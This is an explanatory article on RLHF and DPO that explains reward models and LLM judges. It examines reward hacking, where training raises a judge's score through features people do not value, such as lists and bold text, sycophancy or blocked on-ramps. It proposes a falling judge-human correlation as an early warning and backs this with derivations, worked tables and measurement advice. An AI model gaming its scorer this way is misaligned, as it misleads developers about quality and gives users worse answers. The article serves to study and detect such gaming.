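# Judge-human correlation as a warning sign of reward-model gaming in RLHF and DPO

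## What are reward models, judges, RLHF and DPO?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of fine-tuning a language model so that people prefer its answers. Training involves far more answers than people could rate, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and then use an automated scorer, called a *judge*, in place of people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, learns from the human judgments directly, although in practice it usually involves judges too. A judge only approximates human opinion, so long training can raise its scores while people like the answers no better. One proposed warning sign is a fall in the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for the same answers.

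### From a comparison to a score

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". A human annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make one data point.

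To get from such choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Only the difference counts. Ten points added to both answers leave the prediction where it was, so a score of 4 means little until one knows what a rival answer to the same prompt scored.

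A *reward model* is a language model with a modified output layer, which returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training fits those numbers to the human comparisons by minimising, for each pair,

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

with A as the answer that the person chose. Suppose the reward model starts out scoring B one point above A. It then gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once training has turned the gap round, the loss is 0.31. Developers typically go through the comparisons only once, according to Lambert, to keep the reward model from overfitting to them.

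Bradley-Terry is a convenient simplification of human preferences. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one number. A reward model therefore differs somewhat from people's preferences even before anyone trains a language model against it.

### RLHF and the KL penalty

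The language model under training is the *policy*, π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. It starts as a copy of a model that has already learned to follow instructions from good example answers. Developers keep a frozen version of that starting point, the *reference policy* π₀, to measure how far the policy has moved. In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

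average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts (*on-policy samples*), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Then the loop runs again with the updated policy. A cheaper way to use the same reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers, keeps the one with the highest score and leaves the policy itself alone.

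The second term is the KL penalty. *KL divergence* is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and it is zero when the policy matches the reference policy. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy has a log-ratio of about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty takes 0.23 points off that answer's reward, so a large shift in probability needs a higher reward to justify it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

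### DPO and the implicit reward

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO comes from reading that solution backwards. For any reward r, the best policy, π₁, is

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Estimating that sum is expensive, which makes the formula awkward to use as it stands. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

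r(x, y) = β log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. The Z term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and B and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two policies' probabilities:

−log σ( β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) )

This is the reward-model loss with r(y) replaced by β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which is called the *implicit reward*. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because it computes this reward from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to a response. It doesn't need a reinforcement learning loop either, because the developer trains the policy by minimising the loss on a fixed set of comparisons.

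The sky example shows what β does. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With β at 1, the implicit rewards now assign 80% probability to the annotator's choice. With β at 0.1, they assign it only 53%, and the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from its starting point to fit the same choice. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so the chosen answer can become less probable during training if the rejected one's probability falls faster.

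### Where judges enter DPO

Many judges today are *LLM judges*, language models prompted or further trained to score or compare answers, rather than reward models in the strict sense. Developers typically prompt the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, explain its assessment and finish with A, B or a tie. Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward-model quality, but they cost less to set up, and developers use them widely in both training and evaluation.

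The first place a judge can enter DPO is the labelling of pairs. The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred answer. The original recipe assumed human labellers, but according to Lambert, most modern DPO uses pairs labelled by a strong model. He cites UltraFeedback, an early public dataset with GPT-4's ratings, and a December 2025 example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, whose developers ran a DPO-based stage on data scored by a generative reward model. In another common arrangement, used in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the starting model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become the pair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of replacing annotators with AI judges, which is that training then aims at one model's approximation of human values, including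 its blind spots.

Developers also use judges to help choose between *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. Zhang and colleagues tracked their training runs with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers from a GPT-4 model. Picking the checkpoint with the best result is itself a mild form of optimisation, a best-of-n over saved policies.

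Finally, a judge can produce the results that a paper reports. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer to a comparison answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) evaluated summarisation models by how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

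A *training judge* gives the scores that the policy is optimised for, while an *evaluation judge* only measures results. If GPT-4 does both, by labelling the pairs, selecting the checkpoint and then measuring the win rate, that win rate is rather weak evidence of what people prefer.

### Gaming, over-optimisation and overfitting

A judge can prefer an answer because of its formatting. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a list, made copies without the list formatting but otherwise identical, and asked various judges to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick the list version about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo picked it in about 76% of cases, counting ties as half. A reward model trained on data without lists picked it 51% of the time. When the researchers added 0.7% of extra comparisons to the training data, with the list version always winning, the figure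 rose to 77.5%. They then used reward models of this kind to label pairs for DPO. The resulting policies produced bold text and lists more often than the model they started from, even when the reward model had been trained without the added comparisons.

*Gaming*, more often called reward hacking in the literature, means raising the judge's score through features that people do not value. It doesn't require intent, because training makes whatever scores well more probable, and adding bullets is easier than improving an explanation. Not every list is gaming, since people also favored lists in the human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, though typically less strongly than GPT-4 did. Lists become a problem when they keep raising the judge's score after people have stopped caring about the format. The DPO experiment counted formats but did not ask people to rate the policies, so it shows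 that training amplified a feature the judge rewards, but not whether people found the answers worse, or by how much.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a higher judge score stops bringing higher human preference. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the term to this field. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires true reward to fall, not just level off.

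Neither study measured human preferences. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. Such a stand-in is called a *gold judge*. It makes the "true" score exact and inexpensive to obtain, but that score is defined as whatever the larger model outputs.

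Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones when both are scored with the same metric. An over-optimised policy has really improved at what the judge measures, so the same judge will also give it high scores on new prompts. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires a different standard, ultimately human judgement, rather than a held-out set of prompts. The two problems can occur together, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons is a poorer judge to train against.

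### Correlation between judge and human scores

Let J be the judge's score for a response and H the human score for the same response. The *judge-human correlation*, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between J and H over a set of responses. It equals Σ(J − J̄)(H − H̄) / √(Σ(J − J̄)² · Σ(H − H̄)²), where J̄ and H̄ are the average scores and each sum is over all the responses. The denominator accounts for the spread of both sets of scores, so ρ always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when J rises exactly linearly with H, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when J falls exactly linearly as H rises.

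Here are invented scores for five answers to the sky prompt. People rate each answer from 1 to 5, and the judge is a reward model, whose scores can be negative.

| Answer | H | J, all answers in plain prose | J, answer 1 in bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **ρ** | | **0.8** | **0** |

With plain prose, the five products are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2. They add up to 8, and dividing by the factor of 10 gives a ρ of 0.8. If the worst answer is put into bullet points, people still give it a 1, but the judge raises it from −1 to 3. The products then add up to 0, so gaming one answer in five lowers ρ to 0.

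Pearson's ρ, one of several measures of agreement, does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If bullet points had added four points to the judge's score for each of the five answers, the judge's average would have risen by four and ρ would have stayed at 0.8, even though people liked the answers no more than before.

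## Why would a falling judge-human correlation reveal over-optimisation?

The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores can help reveal over-optimisation, which the judge's average score can't reveal by itself. In an idealised version of RLHF, the sign of that correlation determines whether human scores will rise or fall if training optimises slightly more for the judge's score. The correlation can also start to fall well before human scores do.

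### The covariance identity

With J for the judge's score and t for 1/β, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, or ideal policy, for a single prompt is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) · exp(t·J(y)) / Z(t)

At t = 0 this is the reference policy. A larger t means a weaker KL penalty and more weight on answers that the judge scores highly, so t measures the strength of optimisation.

Taking logarithms gives log π_t(y) = log π₀(y) + t·J(y) − log Z(t). As t grows, the last term changes at a rate equal to the policy's current mean judge score, E_t[J]. Hence

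d log π_t(y)/dt = J(y) − E_t[J]

An answer gains probability if its judge score is above the policy's current average, and loses probability if its score is below. Weighting these changes by the human score H and adding them up over all the answers gives the slope of the mean human score:

dE_t[H]/dt = E_t[H · (J − E_t[J])] = Cov_t(J, H)

The right-hand side is the covariance of J and H over the current policy's answers, which equals ρ times the standard deviations of the two scores. Standard deviations are never negative, so the slope has the same sign as ρ. Mean human score therefore rises while ρ is positive, peaks when ρ falls through zero, and declines while ρ is negative.

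The five sky answers from the earlier table illustrate the identity. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them with probability 1/5. When all the answers are in plain prose, the products of deviations add up to 8, so the covariance is 8/5, or 1.6. Raising t from 0 to 0.1 should therefore add about 0.16 to the mean human score, which does rise from 3 to 3.16. By t = 1 the mean is 4.03. When the worst answer is in bullet points, the covariance starts at zero, and raising t brings no gain in the mean human score even at first. By t = 1 the bulleted answer has 64% of the probability and the mean human score has fallen to 2.12.

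The derivation also holds if H is something other than a human score, such as an answer's length, or a 1 for answers with a list and a 0 for the rest. If 10% of answers contain a list and the judge scores them two points higher on average than the rest, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18, and lists become more common as t rises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a version of this argument to work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They point out that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference policy almost always, or almost never, agrees with those beliefs.

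For the judge's own score, the identity gives a slope of Var_t(J), the variance of the judge's scores. A variance can't be negative, so the judge's average never falls in the ideal case. Dividing the human score's slope by the judge's shows that each one-point rise in the judge's average changes the human average by Cov_t(J, H)/Var_t(J) points. This ratio is the slope of the ordinary regression line of H on J, fitted to the current policy's answers. Drift from the reference policy also grows with t. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence changes at the rate t·Var_t(J), so the human average peaks at the same policy whether it is plotted against KL or t.

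The identity is a standard property of exponential families, the class of distributions that includes π_t, and it appears in several recent papers. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same derivation for a policy whose "judge score" is the model's own log-probability. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the formula to the rate at which probability moves towards a set of hard cases. The closest published statement about over-optimisation is in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which studies soft best-of-n, a method that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λJ). The paper defines the hacking threshold as the value of λ beyond which true reward declines, and shows that the covariance between true reward and the percentile of the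 judge's score is zero there.

### A worked example with a peak

Suppose the judge's scores for the reference policy's answers follow a standard normal distribution, and that people score each answer at

H = J − 0.25J² + noise

where the noise is independent of J and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Up to J = 2, people tend to prefer the answers that the judge scores higher. Beyond 2, the features that earn more judge points make people like the answer less.

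Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(tJ) shifts its mean to t and leaves its standard deviation at 1. The mean human score is then t − 0.25(t² + 1). The covariance between judge and human scores is 1 − 0.5t, which is the derivative of that mean with respect to t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is t²/2.

| t (also the mean of J) | β | KL | Mean H | Covariance | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
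| 0 | no optimisation | 0 | −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | −0.25 | −1.0 | −0.85 |

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the mean human score rises by three quarters of a point, but the judge-human correlation ρ falls from 0.85 to 0.63, and the gain in human score per judge point halves from one point to half a point. These two declines are an early warning of over-optimisation, because they appear while the mean human score is still rising.

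The correlation is also easier to read than the mean human score near the peak. From t = 1.5 to t = 2.5, the mean stays within 0.07 of its maximum, a difference that a small panel of raters would probably miss, while ρ falls from 0.38 to −0.38.

### An imperfect judge without a peak

A judge can make many mistakes without optimisation against it ever lowering true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed the simplest case, which they call regressional Goodhart, where the judge's score J is the true score H plus independent noise Z. If H and Z are both standard normal under the reference policy, tilting that policy by exp(tJ) raises the mean of each by t. The judge's average score then rises by 2t and true quality by t, so half of the apparent gain is noise selected by the optimiser. But true quality keeps rising with t, and the judge-human correlation ρ stays at 0.71.

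If noise of this kind were the only flaw in a judge, the gold score would always rise with the judge's score. Gao and colleagues found that it rose and then fell, and concluded that noise was not the judges' only flaw. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a Gaussian case in which the judge's error may correlate with true quality. It calls the result "benign", meaning that the goal usually rises with the judge's score, but more slowly.

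The two examples show why a change in ρ matters more than its starting level. The judge in the Gaussian case starts with a correlation of only 0.71, yet a developer could optimise against it indefinitely. Optimising against the other judge, which starts at 0.85, becomes harmful after t = 2. A steady, moderate ρ means that the judge's scores overstate progress, whereas a ρ falling towards zero means that progress is running out. A drop still needs checking, because ρ can also fall for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as a narrower range of answers.

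### Limits of the identity

The identity holds for one prompt at a time. Over many prompts, the slope of the mean human score is the average of the covariances within each prompt, which a correlation pooled over all the answers can badly misrepresent. Take an easy prompt and a hard one, with two answers each:

| Prompt | Answer | J | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 5 | 4 |
| Easy | B | 4 | 5 |
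| Hard | C | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | D | 1 | 2 |

Over all four answers, ρ is 0.8 because the judge and people both give higher scores to answers to the easy prompt. But within each prompt, the judge gives the worse answer a higher score. Optimisation can't change which prompts the policy receives, so it moves the policy towards A and C, and the mean human score falls from 3 to 2.5.

The J in the formula must also be the score that training optimises. A separate evaluation judge may agree well with people, but that correlation doesn't determine how the policy changes next. In DPO, the implicit reward replaces J in the exponent, and the judge that labelled the pairs influences the policy only through those comparisons.

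The third assumption is an ideal optimiser, which can freely set the probability of every answer to every prompt. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO is designed to approximate that solution when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently expressive model. A checkpoint halfway through an ordinary run need not match π_t for any t. Khalaf and colleagues give a more general formula that covers such checkpoints. Along any smooth path, mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the average of H · ψ, where ψ is the rate of change of each answer's log-probability. This average is again a covariance, because ψ averages to zero over the policy's answers. For the ideal policy, ψ is J minus its mean. In real training, ψ also depends on the learning rate, the batch of prompts and what the network generalises from one prompt to another, so ρ may reach zero somewhat before or after human scores peak.

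Best-of-n sampling is a cleaner case because it involves no training. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how it changes the mean of H. With n = 2, the change is twice the covariance between H and the judge's percentile under the reference policy.

### Defining a good proxy and a hacked one

The identity describes the next small step from the current policy, but a developer choosing a judge before training wants a guarantee about the whole run. Researchers have tried to define what kind of judge could provide one. They usually call the judge's score the proxy reward and the score that matters the true reward.

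Skalse and colleagues proposed a very demanding definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the mean proxy reward while lowering the mean true reward. Even perfect ranking isn't enough. Suppose people give three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle answer could switch to the worst answer 80% of the time and the best 20% of the time. Its mean judge score would double from 1 to 2, while its mean human score fell from 2 to 1.4. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, summarise the result, a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which no realistic judge does. (The ideal KL-regularised policy is less demanding. A judge that ranks all the answers to a prompt as people do always has a non-negative covariance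 with them, so the policy would never take that switch.)

Laidlaw and colleagues instead define an *r-correlated proxy* as one whose Pearson correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that arise under a chosen base policy. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. A proxy can meet this definition and still be very wrong about answers that the base policy rarely gives. The correlation also pools answers across prompts, so the proxy in the four-answer table above counts as 0.8-correlated.

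In their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under normal human driving. But the policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

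They found the same pattern in all five environments, with a positive correlation under the base policy that broke down under optimisation. One of the five was RLHF, where the median true reward over five runs fell from 16.37 for the base policy to 9.16 after training without any penalty. The true reward here came from a larger reward model, so the result shows a decline in a gold judge's scores, not in human ratings. The researchers chose not to train a policy directly on the gold judge because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

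Under this definition, the warning comes after human scores have peaked. In the worked example, the policy over-optimises from t = 2 onwards, but its human score doesn't fall below the reference policy's until t passes 4. By then ρ has fallen from 0.85 to −0.85, and all the gains from training have been lost.

### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward a policy must keep, given the correlation at the start. In the notation used here, with Δ for the change in a mean from the reference policy π₀ to the policy π,

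ΔH/σ_H ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔJ/σ_J − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The standard deviations σ_H and σ_J and the correlation r come from the reference policy's answers. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's answers. Like KL divergence, it measures drift, but it uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 9 to χ² but only 2.3 to KL.

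The proof rescales both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then takes the judge's score minus r times the true score. This difference has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far its mean can move when the policy changes. That limit is the square-root term in the bound, and any gain in the judge's score beyond it must reflect true quality.

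The bound weakens quickly as t grows. At t = 1 in the worked example, χ² is 1.7 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.43 human points, while the real gain is 0.75. At about t = 1.5 it stops guaranteeing any gain. At t = 2, where human scores peak one point above where they started, χ² is 54 and the bound only rules out a loss of more than 2.5 points. At t = 4, χ² is nearly 9 million and the bound allows a loss of over 2,000 points. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both rewards but no policy brings the bound above zero.

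A sharper proof would not tighten the bound much, because most of its looseness comes from how little information r gives about the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and solves for the worst one. At t = 2 in the worked example, its formula still allows a loss of 2.3 points. This means that some set of human preferences has the same initial correlation with the judge, 0.85, but would make the same training a clear failure. The four answers in the earlier table are a worst case of this kind. If the reference policy gives all four equally often, the formula allows a policy that always gives the judge's favourite to lose up to 0.5 points, which is exactly what it loses.

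### Why agreement at the start guarantees little later

The correlation r is an average over the reference policy's answers, so answers that this policy almost never gives hardly affect it. In the worked example, about 98% of the reference policy's answers score below 2, where people and the judge agree on which answers are better. At t = 4, half of the optimised policy's answers score above 4, but the reference policy gives such an answer about once in 32,000 attempts. A developer who checked the judge on a thousand reference answers would very probably see none that score above 4 and would correctly report a correlation near 0.85.

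Optimisation makes these rare answers more common if the judge scores them highly. Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in average H between the reference policy and π_t equals the covariance, under the reference policy, of H and exp(tJ), divided by Z(t). In principle, the change can therefore be estimated from reference answers alone. But when t is large, the exponential gives enormous weight to the few highest scores, and they note that a small number of rare, very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the effect.

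Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial case of this. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the judge's score, except among the top-scoring answers, where true reward fell as the judge's score rose. Under best-of-n, true reward first rose with n and then declined. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned soft best-of-n already achieved about 10% more true reward at around n = 50 than always picking the answer the judge scored highest.

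Even the weak guarantee disappears for answers that the reference policy never gives. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation then places no constraint on the answers' true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. A language model typically gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the bound still applies formally, but χ² can be so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

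A high correlation measured before training is therefore evidence about little beyond the reference policy's answers. The covariance identity depends on the correlation under the current policy, so a developer who wants to use a falling correlation as a warning has to keep collecting new answers, and human scores for them, during training.

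## How is the correlation measured, and what else can lower it?

A falling ρ is a useful warning only if the developer can distinguish gaming from other causes. A narrower range of responses, noisier ratings or an outdated judge can also lower ρ, so in a sound measurement the developer varies only the policy and records enough information to tell these causes apart.

### Measuring at each checkpoint

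Before training, the developer sets aside a fixed set of prompts that resemble the training prompts but aren't used in training. The developer also keeps the judge's model version, instructions and settings the same throughout. Predicting where training is heading requires using the training judge, because the covariance identity concerns the score that training optimises.

The developer then goes through the same four steps for the reference policy and for each later checkpoint:

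1. Sample at least two new responses to every prompt from the current policy, at the same temperature as in training.
2. Score them with the frozen judge.
3. Shuffle them together with some of the reference policy's responses, and have people rate them all without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which checkpoint wrote what.
4. Compute ρ, the standard deviations of J and H, their covariance and the slope of H on J, and compare each with the reference policy's value, which serves as the baseline.

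Step 1 needs new responses because an unchanged judge will give stored ones the same scores, whatever the policy has learned since. The reference policy's responses in step 3 show whether the raters' standards have drifted, as they can over a project lasting weeks. If people now rate the old responses differently, part of any change in ρ comes from the raters. Having two or more people rate at least some responses also helps, because it shows how well raters agree.

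Average scores are worth recording too, because a bonus that the judge gives to every response doesn't change ρ. Machine translation researchers, who have compared automatic scorers ("metrics") with human ratings for decades, have seen a similar problem. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) examined XCOMET, the best metric in a 2023 competition, which had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of individual Chinese-English translations. XCOMET still overrated one translation system enough to move it from 15th place to 12th.

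### Measures of agreement

Pearson's ρ depends on the sizes of the scores. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that the judge and people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Pairwise accuracy is the share ordered the same way, so without ties τ equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

The five sky answers show how these measures differ. In the last column, the judge gives the bulleted answer an extreme score.

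| Measure | All in plain prose | Answer 1 in bullets, J = 3 | Answer 1 in bullets, J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Spearman | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Kendall | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Going from 3 to 10 changes no ranks, so only Pearson's ρ changes. This sensitivity made translation researchers wary of Pearson's ρ. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that outlying systems disproportionately affected the correlation between metric scores and human judgments, and could completely change the conclusion for some metrics. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), researchers introduced pairwise accuracy in response to this problem.

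Pearson's ρ is sensitive to the size of score differences, which is partly an advantage for RLHF, because training raises the probability of a response scored 10 far more than that of one scored 3. DPO on judge-labelled pairs uses only the winner of each pair, so pairwise accuracy is the more natural measure there.

Ties complicate the rank-based measures. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs of responses from similar models tied. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) warns that the variants of Kendall's τ handle ties inconsistently, and that some are biased against metrics that produce them. A developer should therefore pick one rule for ties at the start and keep it. Otherwise, if the judge begins to give everything the same high score,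 the change in the statistic will be hard to interpret.

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for agreement by chance. Kappa compares two raters who sort items into categories, such as "A is better" and "B is better":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered scales.

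The chance correction in κ can cause a false alarm during training. Suppose the judge and the raters agree on 86% of comparisons between the policy and a fixed opponent. When both prefer the policy half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.72. If the policy improves until both prefer it 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82% and κ drops to 0.22, even though the judge and the raters still agree on 86% of comparisons.

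In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which all the human raters agreed. GPT-4 matched the raters in 85% of them, yet α was −0.05, because GPT-3.5 had won nearly every time.

Alpha also falls when the judge uses the scale differently from people. A judge that is consistently one point too strict has a lower alpha but the same ρ. For the relevance of summaries, Elangovan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25 between the median human rating and G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4, but a Spearman correlation of 0.53 for the same ratings. A developer who switched from one statistic to the other between checkpoints would see a large change unrelated to the policy.

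LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives some evidence about which statistic best predicts the results of training. Researchers used nine reward models to choose preference pairs, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. The reward models' pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted those votes best, while their Spearman and Kendall correlations with human rankings of whole models predicted almost nothing.

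One of the nine, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ranked models on hard prompts almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but picked the response that people preferred only 57% of the time. The policy trained on its choices did no better with voters than the model it started from. Nine reward models are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense because DPO learns from choices between individual responses.

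### Pooled and within-prompt agreement

A developer also has to decide how to group the scores when correlating them. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four options. The developer can pool all the responses, correlate within each prompt and average the results, correlate across prompts for each system separately, or average each system's scores and correlate the averages.

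The researchers tested these options with 32 automatic metrics on six datasets of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at telling two metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half. That is a good reason to use it for choosing between metrics, but not for predicting the effects of training, which depend on agreement within each prompt. In the earlier four-answer example, that agreement was negative even though the pooled ρ was 0.8.

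An extreme case is one of the "sentinel" metrics that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) used to test ways of evaluating metrics. It uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. If it predicts which sentences are hard to translate, it may have a respectable pooled correlation with human ratings, but it can't help anyone choose between two translations of the same sentence.

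Landesberg measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses. Each prompt had four responses from similar models. GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved. The reference scores were quality scores stored with the responses, which Landesberg took as given, so these are not correlations with ratings that people gave for the study.

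The pooled figure is higher because most of the variation was between prompts, namely 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. With those shares,

pooled ρ = 0.77 × (between-prompt ρ) + 0.22 × (within-prompt ρ)

The measured values imply a between-prompt ρ of about 0.53. Holding that constant shows how little the pooled figure would react if agreement within prompts broke down:

| Within-prompt ρ | Pooled ρ |
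|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.27 (measured) | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.41 |
| −0.27 | 0.35 |

In the bottom row, the pooled correlation would still look like that of a mediocre but usable judge, even though training would be lowering the reference scores.

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between J and H after subtracting each prompt's average J and average H from the scores of its responses. With only two responses per prompt, this works better than averaging a separate ρ for each prompt, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 unless they tie.

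### How many labels are enough

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise. The usual 95% interval relies on Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent pairs of scores. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back into correlations.

One study that tracked a training run checkpoint by checkpoint reported correlations of 0.84 and 0.61, which make a convenient example. With 100 labels, the interval for 0.84 runs from 0.77 to 0.89, and the interval for 0.61 from 0.47 to 0.72. A fall of that size is therefore hard to put down to sampling error. Smaller falls are another matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

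n = 2 × (2.8/Δz)² + 3

labels, where Δz is the difference between the two transformed correlations.

| Fall from 0.84 to | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1,050 |
| 0.74 | about 220 |
| 0.61 | about 63 |

The early part of a decline therefore takes the most labels to detect, which makes ρ somewhat less useful as an early warning. Pooling across prompts makes detection much harder. In Landesberg's data, a complete loss of within-prompt agreement lowers the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.41, and detecting that drop would take almost 3,000 independent labels per checkpoint.

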